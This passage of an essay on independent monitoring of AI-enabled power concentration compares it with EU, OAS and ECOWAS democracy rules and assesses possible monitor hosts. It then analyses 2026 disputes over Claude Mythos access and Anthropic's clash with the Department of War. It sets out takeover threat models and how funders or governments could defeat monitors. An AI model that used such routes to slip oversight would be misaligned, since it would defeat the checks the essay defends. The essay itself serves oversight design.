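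Magyar's government is a harder test of fairness. In July 2026 its two-thirds majority amended the constitution to remove the president immediately and reintroduce an age limit that ended the terms of four constitutional judges. An indicator that counted removals of judges would have flagged this, and the similarity to what Orbán did with his own majority is a fair reason to investigate. But the amendment also restored the Constitutional Court's full jurisdiction, limited members of parliament to 12 years in office and reduced the number of laws that require a two-thirds majority to pass. An investigator would have to ask whether the next government could win an election and change course. By that test, the amendment seems to restore checks more than it concentrates power.

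### The rules in the Americas and Africa

The Organization of American States (OAS), the African Union (AU) and the West African bloc ECOWAS also have rules for protecting democracy. They have less money to withhold than the EU and rely more on suspending members.

| Rules | What sets them off | Who decides | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 7 | Serious and persistent breach of EU values | All other national leaders, then a large majority of ministers | Loss of voting and other rights |
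| EU Conditionality Regulation | Breach of the rule of law that affects the EU budget | Qualified majority of ministers | Suspension or loss of EU money |
| Inter-American Democratic Charter (2001) | Unconstitutional interruption of democracy | Two-thirds of OAS members | Suspension from the OAS |
| African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance (in force since 2012) | Coups, takeovers by rebels or mercenaries, refusal to leave after losing an election, constitutional changes that prevent a democratic change of government | The AU's 15-member Peace and Security Council | Suspension, and a ban on coup leaders standing in the elections that follow |
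| ECOWAS democracy protocol (2001) and later sanctions rules | Abrupt end of democracy or massive violations of human rights | Heads of state | Suspension, closed borders, frozen assets and travel bans |

The Inter-American Charter also covers unconstitutional changes that seriously damage democracy without ending it. In such cases, the OAS normally starts with a collective assessment and diplomacy.

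On 28 June 2009, soldiers in Honduras seized President Manuel Zelaya and flew him to Costa Rica. The Organization of American States (OAS) suspended Honduras on 4 July, using this power under the Inter-American Democratic Charter for the first time. The suspension denied the new rulers recognition, but they refused to reinstate Zelaya and held the election already scheduled for November. They had to stay in power for only seven months, until the winner took office in January 2010. The OAS readmitted Honduras in June 2011, after Zelaya had been able to return home.

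ECOWAS had much stronger sanctions available when Niger's presidential guard detained President Mohamed Bazoum on 26 July 2023. Four days later, its leaders closed their borders with Niger, froze the country's state assets, stopped financial transactions with it and gave the coup leaders a week to reinstate Bazoum or face possible military action. Nigeria also cut off its electricity supply to Niger. The AU suspended Niger in August.

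The deadline passed without an invasion. Niger formed an alliance with Mali and Burkina Faso, which also had military governments, and in January 2024 all three announced that they were leaving ECOWAS. The bloc lifted most of its sanctions the following month without having restored Bazoum to office. The three countries formally left in January 2025, and in March Niger's military leader became president for a five-year term.

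ECOWAS had succeeded in the Gambia in January 2017, when President Yahya Jammeh refused to leave office after losing an election. Troops from neighbouring countries entered, and he went into exile. But the Gambia is small, Senegal surrounds it on land, and an elected successor was ready to take over. Niger is much larger and had allies that threatened to fight beside it.

### Do these regimes work?

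Research on military coups is more encouraging than the case of Niger would suggest. Nikolay Marinov and Hein Goemans found in *Coups and Democracy* (2014) that most successful coups before 1991 installed leaders who stayed in power, while most later ones led to competitive elections. The countries most dependent on Western aid held such elections soonest. This fits the idea that outsiders have more influence when they provide something a government needs.

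Jonathan Powell, Trace Lasley and Rebecca Schiel, in *Combating Coups d'État in Africa, 1950–2014* (2016), found that coups became less likely as African organisations adopted rules against them. This is only suggestive, because economic growth and the end of the Cold War could also have reduced coups. The decline did not last. Between August 2020 and August 2023, Africa had at least eight successful coups, including two each in Mali and Burkina Faso.

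Daniela Donno's *Who Is Punished?* (2010) examines how regional organisations in Latin America and post-communist Europe responded to electoral misconduct. They were more likely to enforce their rules when international observers had documented the misconduct, which is some of the best evidence that an independent monitor can make a political body more likely to act. They were less likely to enforce their rules against geopolitically important countries, which suggests that monitoring helps least against the most powerful actors.

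### Open coups and gradual erosion

Critics often say that these bodies respond quickly to coups but slowly, or not at all, when elected leaders dismantle democracy. Several well-known cases fit this pattern.

| Starting point | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Coup in Honduras, June 2009 | OAS suspended Honduras | 6 days |
| Coup in Egypt, July 2013 | AU suspended Egypt | 2 days |
| Coup in Guinea, September 2021 | ECOWAS suspended Guinea | 3 days |
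| Coup in Niger, July 2023 | ECOWAS imposed sanctions | 4 days |
| Article 7 proposal on Hungary, September 2018 | EU suspended funds | More than 4 years |
| OAS secretary general invokes the Charter over Venezuela, May 2016 | OAS never suspended Venezuela | None before Venezuela announced its withdrawal in April 2017 |

These cases are not a random sample, and the comparison is partly unfair because erosion has no obvious starting date. Counting from Orbán's return in 2010 would triple Hungary's delay. Guinea is a better test because ECOWAS dealt with both erosion and a coup there. In 2020 President Alpha Condé used a new constitution to run for a third term, and ECOWAS did not sanction him. When soldiers overthrew him the next year, it suspended Guinea within days.

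Regional bodies have not always suspended members after military takeovers, and have sometimes suspended them for other reasons. The African Union did not suspend Chad in 2021, when the army installed the dead president's son. Mercosur, a South American trade bloc, suspended Paraguay in 2012, a week after its congress removed the president in a rushed but formally legal impeachment. It suspended Venezuela in 2017, a few days after the government held an election for a new assembly with power over the elected parliament. Neither Mercosur suspension followed a military coup, but each followed an event with a definite date that governments could call unacceptable.

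The usual finding therefore seems broadly right, but the visibility of the event may matter as much as the use of force. Self-interest matters too, because presidents have more reason to punish soldiers who overthrow presidents than to punish colleagues who stay in office too long. In 2015 West African leaders considered a regional limit of two presidential terms but dropped it after opposition from Togo and the Gambia, which had no term limits at the time.

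A fast response isn't necessarily effective. ECOWAS acted within days in Niger and failed, while the EU took years over Hungary and eventually got most of the reforms it had asked for. By the time an organisation responds to a coup, the new rulers already control the army and may face prison if they give up, whereas Viktor Orbán, as Hungary's prime minister, still had to win elections.

### What carries over to AI

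Designers of an AI monitor could help political bodies act earlier by dividing a gradual process into dated events. If a ministry's AI gradually takes over contract approval, a composite index might rise from 50 to 55 without anyone feeling obliged to respond. A committee would have something definite to discuss if the monitor reported that the number of officials who must approve a large contract fell from three to one on 3 March.

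The monitor should also be separate from the body that decides on the response. The Commission writes the Rule of Law Report, proposes financial penalties, judges whether a government has met the conditions for lifting them, and works with the same government on matters such as Ukraine, so people can reasonably suspect a bargain even when it acts honestly. CEPS recommends clear indicators and decisions based on independent assessments, partly so that governments are treated more equally. For AI, a host with no contracts or policies to negotiate could publish the finding, and a court, regulator or legislature could then decide what to do. The same separation should apply to lifting a penalty, which should also require published evidence that each condition has been met in practice.

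Another lesson is to prepare penalties before they are needed. For most of Orbán's first decade back in office, the EU had no general power to suspend funding over breaches of the rule of law, and his allies could block action under Article 7. Once the EU gained that power over funding, it needed a court judgment and an eight-month procedure before it could use it. Governments that buy AI could write their conditions into contracts now. A contract might require two people to approve any removal of a model's safeguards, and let the government withhold part of the payment if an auditor finds that one executive can remove them alone. Hospitals and other users should keep their service while the government withholds the money.

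The consequences also need to be ones that officials are willing to impose. The Commission has proposed that under the long-term EU budget that starts in 2028, governments would permanently lose suspended money after one year. CEPS warns that the Commission may hesitate to suspend the money at all if a country cannot realistically carry out the reforms in that time, and suggests allowing justified extensions to two or three years. Similarly, a regulator might never use a rule that cancelled a company's largest contract after 30 days if fixing the problem took 60.

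### Where the analogy fails

Conditionality depends on withholding something the other side needs. An AI company with customers around the world may need very little from any regional organisation, and it could leave a market as Niger left ECOWAS. It needs chips, data centres, electricity and investment, but other companies control most of these, and some of those companies profit from its growth. The company's home government could restrict several of these inputs, but that government may be one of the actors the monitor is watching.

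No outside body has comparable leverage over the strongest state. If a US president gained sole command of AI systems across the army and civil service, the OAS could in theory suspend the United States, but the US is the organisation's largest funder and hosts its headquarters. Other countries could withhold cooperation or particular exports, such as the Dutch machines used to make advanced chips. But a government that already had the chips it needed might endure that for years, and the countries applying the pressure could suffer as much as their target.

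An AI-enabled seizure of power might also leave less time to respond than the EU had in Hungary. More than three and a half years passed between the EU's suspension of Hungary's funds and the reforms that ended it, with an election in between. On Davidson's timescale, an AI-enabled seizure could be over before the next election. Even if an election came first, a leader with obedient AI in the security services might be able to ignore a defeat instead of conceding as Orbán did.

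Pressure on the most powerful actors would therefore have to come from domestic institutions. A legislature could fund military AI for only a few months at a time and require an auditor to confirm before each renewal that no single person can command the systems. Legislators would have to adopt that rule while the armed forces still needed their money and still had enough people who could refuse an illegal order.

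## Who could run an independent monitor

A host's independence depends mostly on laws, budgets and contracts, so outsiders can check it without judging anyone's character. They can start with five questions.

| Question | What to look up |
|---|---|
| Who appoints? | Who chooses the head, who can dismiss them, and how long they serve |
| Who pays? | The largest funder's share, and how soon it could stop paying |
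| Who can demand data? | Whether the host has a legal right to documents or needs the owner's consent |
| Who can block publication? | Whose approval a report needs, and what happens if they never give it |
| Which state's law applies? | Which governments can give orders to the host, its staff or the companies it studies |

A single weakness can compromise a monitor that is independent in other respects. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after the bureau published weak employment figures. Nobody had blocked the figures, but any successor would know that publishing bad news could get them fired. In October 2019 Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of parliamentarians with access to secret material, sent Prime Minister Boris Johnson a report on the threat from Russia. He did not clear it for publication before that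 December's general election, and it was not published until July 2020.

The law can affect a monitor's work even if no government controls its host. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own non-US employees, from some of its models. Anthropic disabled them worldwide until the department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to the Kurdish outlet Rudaw. A British or Japanese monitor testing those models would have lost access, although the order had nothing to do with monitoring.

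A host also needs staff who understand access logs and model evaluations, the speed to publish while there is still time to act, and enough legitimacy that people accept a reading even when it embarrasses their own side. Expertise can conflict with independence, because many of the people who know the best models work for the companies that build them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise in which the UN's panel would have no more than three experts with industry ties in each working group, and separate advisory councils for industry and civil society. A power monitor could copy this, provided that nobody judged readings about their own employer.

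### The UN's scientific panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the nearest thing to a global monitor, and the United Nations' *FAQ* describes it as an "early-warning system". The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. Secretary-General António Guterres had recommended them from more than 2,600 applicants. They serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation.

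The panel is well protected against censorship because the UN does not review or approve its findings. By contrast, governments approve the main summary of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) line by line. The AI panel is also fast. It published a preliminary report in July 2026, four months after its first meeting, and plans its first comprehensive report for 2027 (United Nations, 2026). In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke puts the IPCC's cycle at six to seven years, which is longer than Davidson thinks an AI power grab might take. Oweke adds that the short briefs the AI panel can issue between annual reports get less scientific scrutiny.

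The panel's great weakness is its lack of access. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), it synthesises existing research, so it cannot demand anything from a company or a ministry. Its present remit also excludes military AI, so it could not examine whether one person commands an army's AI systems. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) does warn that the concentration of AI capabilities in a few firms and countries "could enable authoritarian capture".

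The UN Scientific Panel on AI is funded by voluntary contributions, and the donors named so far are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology industry. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) objects that the report gives no amounts or conditions for the contributions and no declarations of members' interests, but stresses that this is not evidence of capture. Tech Policy Press, the magazine that published the criticism, disclosed below the article that it had also received Omidyar money, which suggests that funders with no connection to the subject are hard to find.

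The worry grew in September, when *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported close links between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Oweke, four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Members have to disclose their interests to the UN, but outsiders can't check the disclosures unless the UN publishes them. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to do something similar and to have a standing committee that can exclude members from work on which they have a conflict.

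The panel has broad legitimacy because its members come from every region, but the United States objected to their appointment. A US representative named Lovelace said the country would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to authoritarian influence, the Philippine newspaper Inquirer reported. Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says that too much government involvement damages a scientific body's credibility, while complete isolation makes governments ignore it. During the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the panel's administration, and richer countries opposed any such role. States still kept an important form of control, because the General Assembly may decide in its 2027–28 session whether the panel continues on its present terms.

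McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, faults the panel for identifying concentrated control without recommending that anyone redistribute it. This matters less for a monitor, since its host can measure concentration well and leave the remedies to others. McNeil's more troubling point is that the UN also wants AI to spread quickly, and that a proposed Global AI Fund might depend on computing power and expertise from the dominant companies. If the UN asks those companies for help, a UN body hosting the monitor would have a reason not to offend them.

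A stronger mandate is on the agenda, but so far only as a request. In November 2026, Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight and credible ways to evaluate powerful systems, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

### Bodies that governments run

The International AI Safety Report, whose second edition came out in February 2026, reviews research on what advanced AI can do and what risks it carries. The UK government commissioned it, and representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the UN oversaw the work. The authors control the content, but British officials run the secretariat. Like the UN panel, the report relies on existing research. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs or co-chairs both bodies. His role in both brings experience, but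 it makes agreement between their reports weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups.

The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, runs an observatory that tracks AI policies in 69 countries. Its statisticians have long experience with composite indices. It can collect information that members and companies volunteer, but cannot force either to answer. It would be a good place to agree on definitions, such as when internal use of a model begins. Member governments fund the OECD, with the United States contributing the most, and their committees approve many of its reports before publication, so it would be poorly placed to accuse a member government of wrongdoing.

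National AI security institutes have far more access to AI companies' models than most outside organizations. Britain's institute, part of a government department, has tested leading models before release under agreements with the companies. Its staff are among the few people outside the companies with the skills to assess an unreleased model. But these institutes answer to ministers. In 2025 the British and American governments both renamed their institutes and changed their priorities without passing a law. A minister could as easily tell an institute to stop measuring who controls AI.

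Governments can also bring outside experts together without giving them access to secrets. Singapore's media and technology regulator helped run the secretariat for *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed as individuals, including staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Huawei and of the British, Japanese and Korean institutes. This shows that rivals can work on a shared text that a government helps to organize. But they were agreeing on research priorities, which the consensus describes as benefiting everyone with little loss of competitive advantage. It would be much harder for them to agree that one contributor's employer was gaining too much power.

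### Auditors and parliaments

Audit offices are underrated candidates. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress, and its head serves a single 15-year term. The president nominates the head after a congressional commission suggests candidates, but only Congress can remove him or her. In Britain, the head of the National Audit Office serves ten years and is an officer of the House of Commons. Both offices have legal rights to government records and publish most of what they find. The GAO already audits the Defense Department, including its use of AI, so it covers military AI, which the UN panel has to leave out.

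Neither office has a general right to inspect an AI company that does no business with the government. The British office is not allowed to question the merits of government policy. The GAO can sue an agency for records, but not for those that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. When it sued in 2002 for records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, a federal court dismissed the case. Congress has since strengthened the GAO's right to sue. Audits also tend to take many months, although checking who can change a ministry's AI system should be quicker than judging whether a weapons programme gives value for money.

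Parliamentary committees have more democratic legitimacy than any auditor, and can summon ministers and company executives. But the governing party often has a majority on them, and their members rarely have the time or training to take regular measurements. They are better suited to receiving warnings and deciding how to respond.

### Universities and non-profit groups

Kim and colleagues, who proposed the AI Power Disparity Index, suggest that experts from universities, industry, government and civil society update it together, ideally under an established initiative such as Stanford University's AI Index. This annual report already has a large audience, and its staff have collected data on AI for years, so a new monitor that joined it would not have to build its own reputation. The monitor would also inherit Stanford's ties to the AI industry. The university is in Silicon Valley, and past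 editions of the AI Index have listed Google and OpenAI among their supporters. A power index would need its own budget and editorial board, so that a company could not influence it by threatening to stop supporting the larger report.

American universities are also vulnerable to pressure from their government. In April 2025 the Trump administration froze more than $2 billion in research grants to Harvard after the university rejected its demands. A judge ruled the freeze unlawful that September, but a smaller university might have given in before then.

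Non-profit research groups are usually faster. Epoch AI publishes data throughout the year, and METR has already assessed internal models at four companies. These groups' boards appoint their leaders, and donors fund most of their work. METR has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although companies have given it free use of their models.

A monitor's host should refuse any contract that restricts what it may say about its own funding. Even a good group can accept such terms. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to create a mathematics benchmark called FrontierMath, and the agreement kept Epoch from disclosing the funding until around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems for the benchmark had not known who was paying for it. Epoch later admitted that it should have been more open.

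| Candidate | Who appoints and pays | What it can see | Who could stop or delay a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | General Assembly; voluntary donors | Existing research, but nothing on military AI | Nobody directly, though states could change its terms |
| International AI Safety Report | UK government, with international advisers | Existing research | The authors control the content; the UK could end its support |
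| OECD | Member governments | What governments and companies volunteer | Member governments, where a report needs approval |
| National AI security institutes | Ministers | Some unreleased models, by agreement | Ministers and companies |
| Audit offices | Mainly legislatures, with long terms for the head | Most government records, few company records | Agencies that refuse records or keep them classified |
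| University indices | Universities; grants and sponsors | Mostly public data | Nobody directly, though funders could leave |
| Non-profit research groups | Their own boards; donors | Public data, or secrets by agreement | Companies, for information given in confidence |

### Access against independence

No row in the table combines full access with full freedom to publish, because the owner of private information can set conditions for sharing it. METR saw Anthropic's private evidence but had to accept redactions. Epoch AI can publish satellite images freely but cannot see who commands the models inside a data centre. Tucker and colleagues find the same problem in the UN panel's work. The panel warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet it relies heavily on evidence from developers for its own claims about AI capabilities.

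*Algorithms under scrunity*, a post on the website of the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, argues for independent AI observatories, which it compares to the public health observatories that track disease. They would record where organisations use AI, study whom it harms, and publish the results for regulators, journalists and the people affected. The post argues that regulators are often short of staff and react late, that companies design the audits they pay for to limit their own liability, and that academics have little incentive to publish in time to be useful. An observatory could fill the gap because monitoring would be its only job.

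One of the author's examples is SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud that the Dutch government used mainly in poor neighbourhoods until a court stopped it in 2020 for violating human rights. The author thinks an observatory could have exposed the problem years earlier. That is possible, but the government kept the system's risk model secret, and even the court could not check how it worked. Without a right to see the model, an observatory would have known where the government was using SyRI but not how it selected people.

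The author says that companies cannot suppress an observatory's findings the way they can suppress an audit they commissioned, but accepts that observatories may soften their criticism if they depend on governments or companies. The author proposes funding observatories at arm's length, through research councils or several donors together, and requiring AI developers and users by law to give them data. These remedies are sensible, but the observatory would still rely on a state to pass and enforce that law, even when it is monitoring that same state.

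The best host probably depends on whom the monitor is watching. A national institute or an auditor with legal powers can monitor companies well because the state behind it is stronger than they are. A host that is abroad, or that answers to the opposition as well as the government, can better monitor the state. The worst case is an alliance between a head of state and an AI company, because the government could shield the company from inspectors and the company could deny access to everyone else.

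### When the readings implicate the funder

Suppose a monitor finds that a US president's office alone can command the AI systems that approve federal contracts and direct the security services. The monitor has a single host in Washington, which depends on the government for data, and the federal government pays $4 million of its $10 million annual cost. The president could stop the monitoring by having officials cut the money, classify the records or press for a new director.

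Governments can interfere with both official and independent monitors, as Argentina's did with inflation figures. From 2007 it replaced senior staff at the national statistics institute, which then reported inflation far below independent economists' estimates. In 2011 it began fining economists who published their own figures. Opposition members of Congress, whom parliamentary immunity protected from the fines, then published the average of the private estimates every month. The International Monetary Fund censured Argentina in 2013 over the quality of its official data. Independent estimates kept reaching the public because several groups were measuring inflation and people other than the economists could publish the results. This approach would be harder to apply to military AI, because anyone can record prices but only insiders can see who gives orders to an army's AI.

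Several hosts could run the monitor from shared data. If each of three hosts has a 50% chance of publishing a reading despite pressure, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. If all three depend on the same federal grants, they may all stay silent for the same reason, and the figure falls towards 50%. More hosts also produce more false warnings. If each wrongly issues a warning in 10% of harmless cases, again independently, at least one does so in 27% of them. Sharing data lets hosts check one another's calculations, but an error in the data affects all their readings. If a president cuts off the source, every host loses the data it needs for new readings, though past readings survive if a host abroad keeps a copy.

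**One body could measure and another could warn.** The EU's experience with Hungary favours separating the monitor from those who decide on penalties. The monitor itself could be divided in the same way. Statisticians would publish a reading under fixed rules, and a panel with members from both main parties would decide whether it justified a warning. The statisticians could then stay out of the political argument, and the panel could not adjust the figures. The reading should go straight to the public, because if it went to the panel first, the president could keep it hidden by delaying the panel. The president's allies on the panel could still vote against a warning, but they could not hide the number. The panel should also be free to warn that a reading is missing.

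Money from several sources would make the host's reserve last longer. A reserve of $6 million could replace the lost federal money for 18 months. If no funder paid more than 20% of the budget, losing one would leave a gap of $2 million a year, and the same reserve would last three years, probably long enough to find other donors. Tucker and colleagues recommend pooled contributions for the UN panel so that nobody can link one government's money to a particular result. The number of donors can be misleading, though, because ten foundations whose wealth depends on the same AI company might all lose interest in the same reading. Diverse funding keeps the host running in the hard case, but it does not give anyone access to the president's computer systems.

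**Legal access with a right to publish** is the only one of the four arrangements that could produce the reading. The law would let auditors check who can command each agency's AI systems and would make publication the default. For example, the report could come out after 30 days with only the redactions a judge had approved, so that nobody could delay it as Johnson delayed the report on Russia. If an agency refused access, the auditors would have to publish the refusal and its date.

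The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has faced a mild form of pressure from the government it audits. In 2025 it found several times that the Trump administration had unlawfully withheld money that Congress had approved. The White House budget director said the office should not exist, and a House committee proposed cutting its budget by about half. Congress did not adopt the cut, and the office's findings stayed public, but the findings did not by themselves make the administration release the money. The 15-year term of the GAO's head also ended that December, which allowed the president to nominate a successor. A long term protects an auditor only until it expires, so the law should specify who takes over if the president and the Senate leave the post empty or choose a loyalist.

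The best design probably combines several bodies, each guarding against a different failure. An audit office would have the legal access and publish on fixed dates. A group of universities and non-profits, with at least one member abroad and no funder above 20%, would publish the indicators that need only public data and keep copies of everything the auditors released. A cross-party panel would issue the warnings. A national AI security institute could lend the auditors technical staff for monitoring the companies, as long as ministers could not recall those staff during an audit.

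In the hard case, the president's office would probably refuse the auditors access, citing national security, and the courts might take a year to decide. Meanwhile, the auditors would publish "access refused" on the date the reading was due, the foreign member would repeat it, and the panel would have to say whether it thought the refusal warranted a warning. The refusal would give Congress a dated event to act on, and Congress could make further funding for those systems conditional on letting the auditors in. It would not prove that the president alone commands the systems, because some secrecy about the security services is legitimate.

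This design would fail if the president's party controlled Congress and did not want to know. A foreign host could still publish the refusal, but could not compel anyone to answer. Legislators therefore have the most reason to agree on the design while neither party knows who will be in office when the auditors first report.

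## Testing the design on events of 2026

Three disputes from 2026 show how a monitor might handle real events. They concern Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview, the company's fight with the US Department of War, and a lawsuit over AI companies' calls to slow down. Each account gives the documented facts first, then judgements about what a host should have reported under a separate heading. Nobody had set thresholds before these events, so the ones used here benefit from hindsight and cannot show how accurate a monitor would have been.

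### The restriction of Mythos

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it named 11 outside organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, that would use the model to find and fix software flaws in a programme called Project Glasswing. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic argued that hacking ability like the model's would soon spread, perhaps to people who would not use it safely, and that defenders needed a head start. It also published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

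Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries would join the project. The company expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. It said that, to its knowledge, nobody yet had safeguards good enough to offer models with such hacking ability to everyone.

A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that Fable 5 passes requests about cybersecurity and biology to a different model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic gave a small group of defenders Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. The public therefore got most of the new model's abilities in June, but not its hacking ability.

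### What a host could have reported about Mythos

The delay between internal use and release would have been the first indicator to change. If the count began with the first staff use on 24 February and partners were not treated as outsiders, the delay would have passed the illustrative 90-day threshold on 25 May. Fable 5 came out 15 days later, and a host that accepted it as the public version of Mythos would have stopped counting at 105 days. That would have been a mistake for hacking ability, which the public still could not use. A host should measure the delay separately for each dangerous capability.

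The host would not have needed to wait until May, because the restriction and the date of first use were public from 7 April. The important missing facts were internal: how many employees could use the model without safeguards, what they used it for, and whether anyone independent checked the logs.

A warning that one company was deciding who could use an unusually powerful hacking tool would have been correct, but no public evidence would have supported a warning that Anthropic was seizing power. The first warning justifies questions and an audit of the access records, the two mildest steps on the ladder of responses, but not forcing the company to release the model.

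### Exclusive access against proliferation

Forcing a release would have replaced one danger with another. In the Forethought paper, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that different actors could keep one another in check if everyone had the same capabilities, whereas a small group with a large lead in hacking could find flaws in many military systems at once, disable some and take control of others. The three also expect developers to keep advanced hacking ability from the public for safety reasons, since a release that ended the lead would equip criminals too.

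Their middle course is to share such capabilities with several independent stakeholders. The developer loses its exclusive lead, and the others can learn what the model can do and fix the systems it could be used to attack. Criminals get access only if a recipient misuses its own access or loses control of it. The arrangement limits the developer's power only if the recipients are independent of the developer and would object if it abused its position.

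Project Glasswing partly fits this description. The partners included competitors such as Google, and the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using Mythos in April. But Anthropic chose the partners mainly for the software they maintain, and some, including Amazon and Google, also invest in the company. The named launch partners included no court or legislature. In June the Commerce Department's export order showed that the executive branch could also cut off access, so a president and a company acting together could have excluded everyone else.

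Adding partners also raises the risk of misuse. Suppose each organisation has a 0.1% chance per year of letting a criminal use the model. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one failure is about 5% a year, and with 200 it is about 18%. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations will eventually need the most advanced cyber tools, and at that scale a failure would be almost certain without better safeguards. Going from one organisation to five independent ones does far more to end exclusive access than going from 50 to 200, which mainly helps defenders. A monitor should therefore record how many organisations have access, which ones they are, and who can revoke it.

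People disagreed about Anthropic's motives. The software developer Willison (2026) accepted the security argument in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. When Amodei said in June that the government should be able to block dangerous models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of locking in its own dominance or using fear as marketing. Both motives could be present, and a host has no good way to measure them, but it can track how long the restriction lasts. If the purpose is to give defenders time, the restriction should ease as they fix their software and as rivals release similar models. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* already mentions OpenAI's GPT-5.6 alongside Mythos as a model with advanced cyber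 capabilities.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, began using a special version of Anthropic's Claude in March 2025. The terms of use had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department demanded that Anthropic remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses".

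Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that AI allowed forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it did not, he said he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March. It was the first time the government had applied this label to an American company, according to NTD's *Federal Judge Blocks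 Pentagon’s Designation of Anthropic as Supply-Chain Risk*.

Anthropic sued, and the courts ruled differently. Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the designation on 26 March. But the department had made it under two separate laws (A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*), and the injunction covered only one of them. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington, DC, refused to suspend the designation while Anthropic's other case continued, though it wanted a speedy final decision (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026)).

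On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, penalized it without first giving it a chance to respond, and gone beyond what the supply chain law allowed. She left the department free to choose another supplier. But Under Secretary Emil Michael said that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. He may have been relying on the second law.

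Congress's formal role was to receive notice. The law required Hegseth to write to several committees, and his letters did not describe any milder measures he had considered.

### State overreach or a corporate veto?

On one reading, the government used its buying power to punish a company for refusing to remove limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, two uses that could help a leader escape control. The penalties went far beyond the disputed contract. The government's only written justification was a four-page memorandum dated after Trump and Hegseth announced their decisions. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. Officials later discussed working with the company on Mythos. Lin concluded that none of this fitted a genuine fear of sabotage.

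On the other reading, a private company was limiting an elected government. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Voters can't remove Anthropic's chief executive as they can a president, and Congress had not banned the two uses. According to Michael, Anthropic said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic's supporters could see an exception as flexibility, but a commander might reasonably see the call as having to get a private company's approval in the middle of a war.

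The first reading concerns the government's power over its AI suppliers and the second concerns the suppliers' power over the government, so a monitor should measure each separately. Anthropic had little power over what the department did. It could not see the department's prompts, or change or shut down a model once the department had it, so only the contract enforced the limits. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The government, by contrast, could cut off federal business and put pressure on every military contractor at once. These facts favor the first reading. The second would be stronger if the armed forces had only one usable supplier, or if that supplier could disable its model remotely. Useful indicators would be how long the department would need to replace each supplier and whether any supplier can interfere with a deployed model.

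A reasonable threshold would be a government penalty that reaches beyond the disputed contract. Trump and Hegseth crossed that threshold in public posts on 27 February. The host could not have tested the sabotage claim then, because the memorandum and many of the emails became available only through the lawsuit. But the host could still have warned that the executive was using exceptional penalties to remove a private limit on its power. Lin's August ruling supports that warning.

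A report that the president had escaped all control would have been wrong, because the dispute fell far short of what Stead and Hobbs call extreme power concentration and Anthropic could still win in court.

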